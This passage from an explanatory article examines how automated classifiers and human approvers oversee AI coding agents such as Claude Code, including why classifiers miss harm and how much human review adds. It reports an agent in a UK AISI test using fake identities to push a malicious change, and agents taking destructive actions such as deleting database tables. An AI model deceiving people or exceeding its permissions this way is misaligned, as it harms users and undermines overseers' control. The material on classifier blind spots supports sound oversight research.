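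The two sides want many of the same things, including firm limits on agents and fewer approval requests. They disagree about whether people would stay reliable for months under better conditions. The experiments on approval requests were too short to settle this.

### What an automated check may miss

Users often have wishes they haven't written down. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The user would probably know this on reading the command, but the classifier has to infer it from the conversation.

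Writing more rules in advance only partly helps, because people in Yan's experiment blocked more unrequested actions when they decided on each one than when they set standing rules. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so it has one less way to learn what the user wants.

An automated check can miss even an instruction the user has stated. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block the agent from uploading code, but it has to find the message in the conversation each time it checks an action. When the software shortens a long conversation, it may remove that message, much as OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Anthropic therefore recommends a written rule for anything the agent must never do.

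The classifier may also make the same mistakes as the agent. In Claude Code, both are normally Claude models, so they may misread an instruction in the same way. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier stops the agent from passing on its reasoning, but it can't remove errors that both models learned in training. A classifier from another company might make different mistakes, though this wouldn't help when neither model has the necessary facts. In the tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues, the agent and the classifier came from different companies, and the classifier still let most of the hidden harm through.

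Software also can't take responsibility for the outcome. According to The Next Web, IBM warns that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", in which a person takes the blame for decisions they had little real control over. Amazon's policy of holding the deployer responsible partly avoids this, because the deployer chooses the agent's permissions. The policy also makes the deployer bear more of the loss, which gives them a reason to set tight limits. But it can't help them stop a harmful action they never see.

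### Dividing the work

Software could review routine commands while people review plans and irreversible actions. Claude Code already supports part of this. A user can ask for a plan, read it, and choose an option that approves it and starts auto mode.

Irreversible actions, however, do not always go to a person for approval. If an agent tries to delete the user's home directory, Claude Code asks the user in manual mode and even in the mode that skips almost all other checks. In auto mode, the classifier decides instead, according to the documentation from September 2026. Users who want to make such decisions themselves have to write a rule that forces an approval request. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but it reports no test of how well they do so.

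Researchers have tested automated review most thoroughly on routine commands, and the results are good when the danger is visible in the command itself. The evidence on plans is weaker. Users do push back on plans, rejecting 39% of Claude Code's, but in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, prompting people to question a plan did not significantly reduce their acceptance of faulty ones. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers also tend to treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. Agents sometimes depart from their plans, so a person or an automated check still has to review the actions that follow.

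People can catch serious harm. In July 2026, an agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used fake identities to push a malicious change to a public software project, and a human maintainer caught and refused it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

How much human review adds to the classifier depends on how well people judge what it allows. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 80 are irreversible (the 0.8% that Anthropic estimated for agents built on its models) and 10 of those are harmful. Suppose also that the classifier blocks 83% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, as in the March tests:

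| Who reviews the irreversible actions | Approval requests | Harmful actions that run (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0 | 1.7 |
| Classifier, then a person who catches 5% of the rest | 71 | 1.6 |
| Classifier, then a person who catches 76% of the rest | 71 | 0.4 |

Anthropic's testers refused 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed (6 of 116), while people who saw a consequence statement refused 76% of harmful actions. A person who reviews as the testers did would add almost no protection. Approval requests that state consequences could prevent most of the remaining harm, but they would take about 40 minutes to read and lead to ten needless refusals. They would then be worthwhile for these 71 decisions, though not for the other 9,920 actions.

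The 76% is probably optimistic, because actions that get past a classifier may also be harder for people to judge. But about one in 42 of these requests would be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 if the person reviewed every action. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so overseers might do better with the shorter list. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement as a whole, with people answering only the requests that a classifier has already allowed.

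The software also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. If it sent only half of them to the person, even the better reviewer would let about one harmful action run instead of 0.4. Deleting a database is easy to put on a list of irreversible actions, but a command such as "make migrate" looks routine, and in one of Wu, Chen and colleagues' tests it also deleted three database tables.
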